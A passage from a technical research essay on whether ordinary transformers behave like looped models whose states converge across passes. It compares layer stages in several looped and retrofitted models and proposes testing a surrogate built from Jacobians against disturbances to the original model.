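Looped models show that attention heads and MLPs can form a system that settles separately for each prompt and still predicts text well. Ordinary transformers lack much of what this requires. Blayney and colleagues tested networks with random weights and found that none settled unless the input entered again on every pass. One type seemed to settle when they compared only the directions of its states, but the states were growing without limit, which is another case of dilution. An ordinary transformer receives its input once, and its skip connections carry the old state forward at full strength (ρ = 1). Its layers can still cancel particular disturbances, but the architecture doesn't favour general convergence.

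The repeated unit also differs from what a dynamical account of ordinary transformers would need. Blayney and colleagues compared how widely attention spreads at each layer. In one pass, Ouro's 24 layers went through much the same stages as the whole stack of an ordinary Llama model, and Parcae's passes resembled a version of Parcae trained without loops. Huginn did not match any ordinary model they knew of. Where the resemblance holds, an ordinary transformer corresponds to one pass through a loop rather than to repeated passes. The layers within a pass do different jobs, and a single pass doesn't show where repeating it would lead.

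Retrofitted Llama is the closest link between ordinary and looped transformers, because researchers made it by adding a loop to an ordinary Llama model and training it further. It kept the original's stages, with the middle ones repeating, and its states converge. Similarly, Balef and colleagues trained one looped layer to perform about as well as a six-layer model for tabular data, with 20% of its parameters. In both cases, though, the new training may have created the convergence. These results show that a shared map can do the same job as separate layers, but not that the separate layers were already approximating one.

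A surrogate for an ordinary language model could provide stronger evidence if researchers tested it on states other than those it learned to reproduce. They could train the surrogate only on undisturbed text, then use its Jacobians to predict which disturbances the original model will remove and over how many layers. To test the predictions, they would add those disturbances to the original model. An untrained network with its own surrogate would serve as the baseline.
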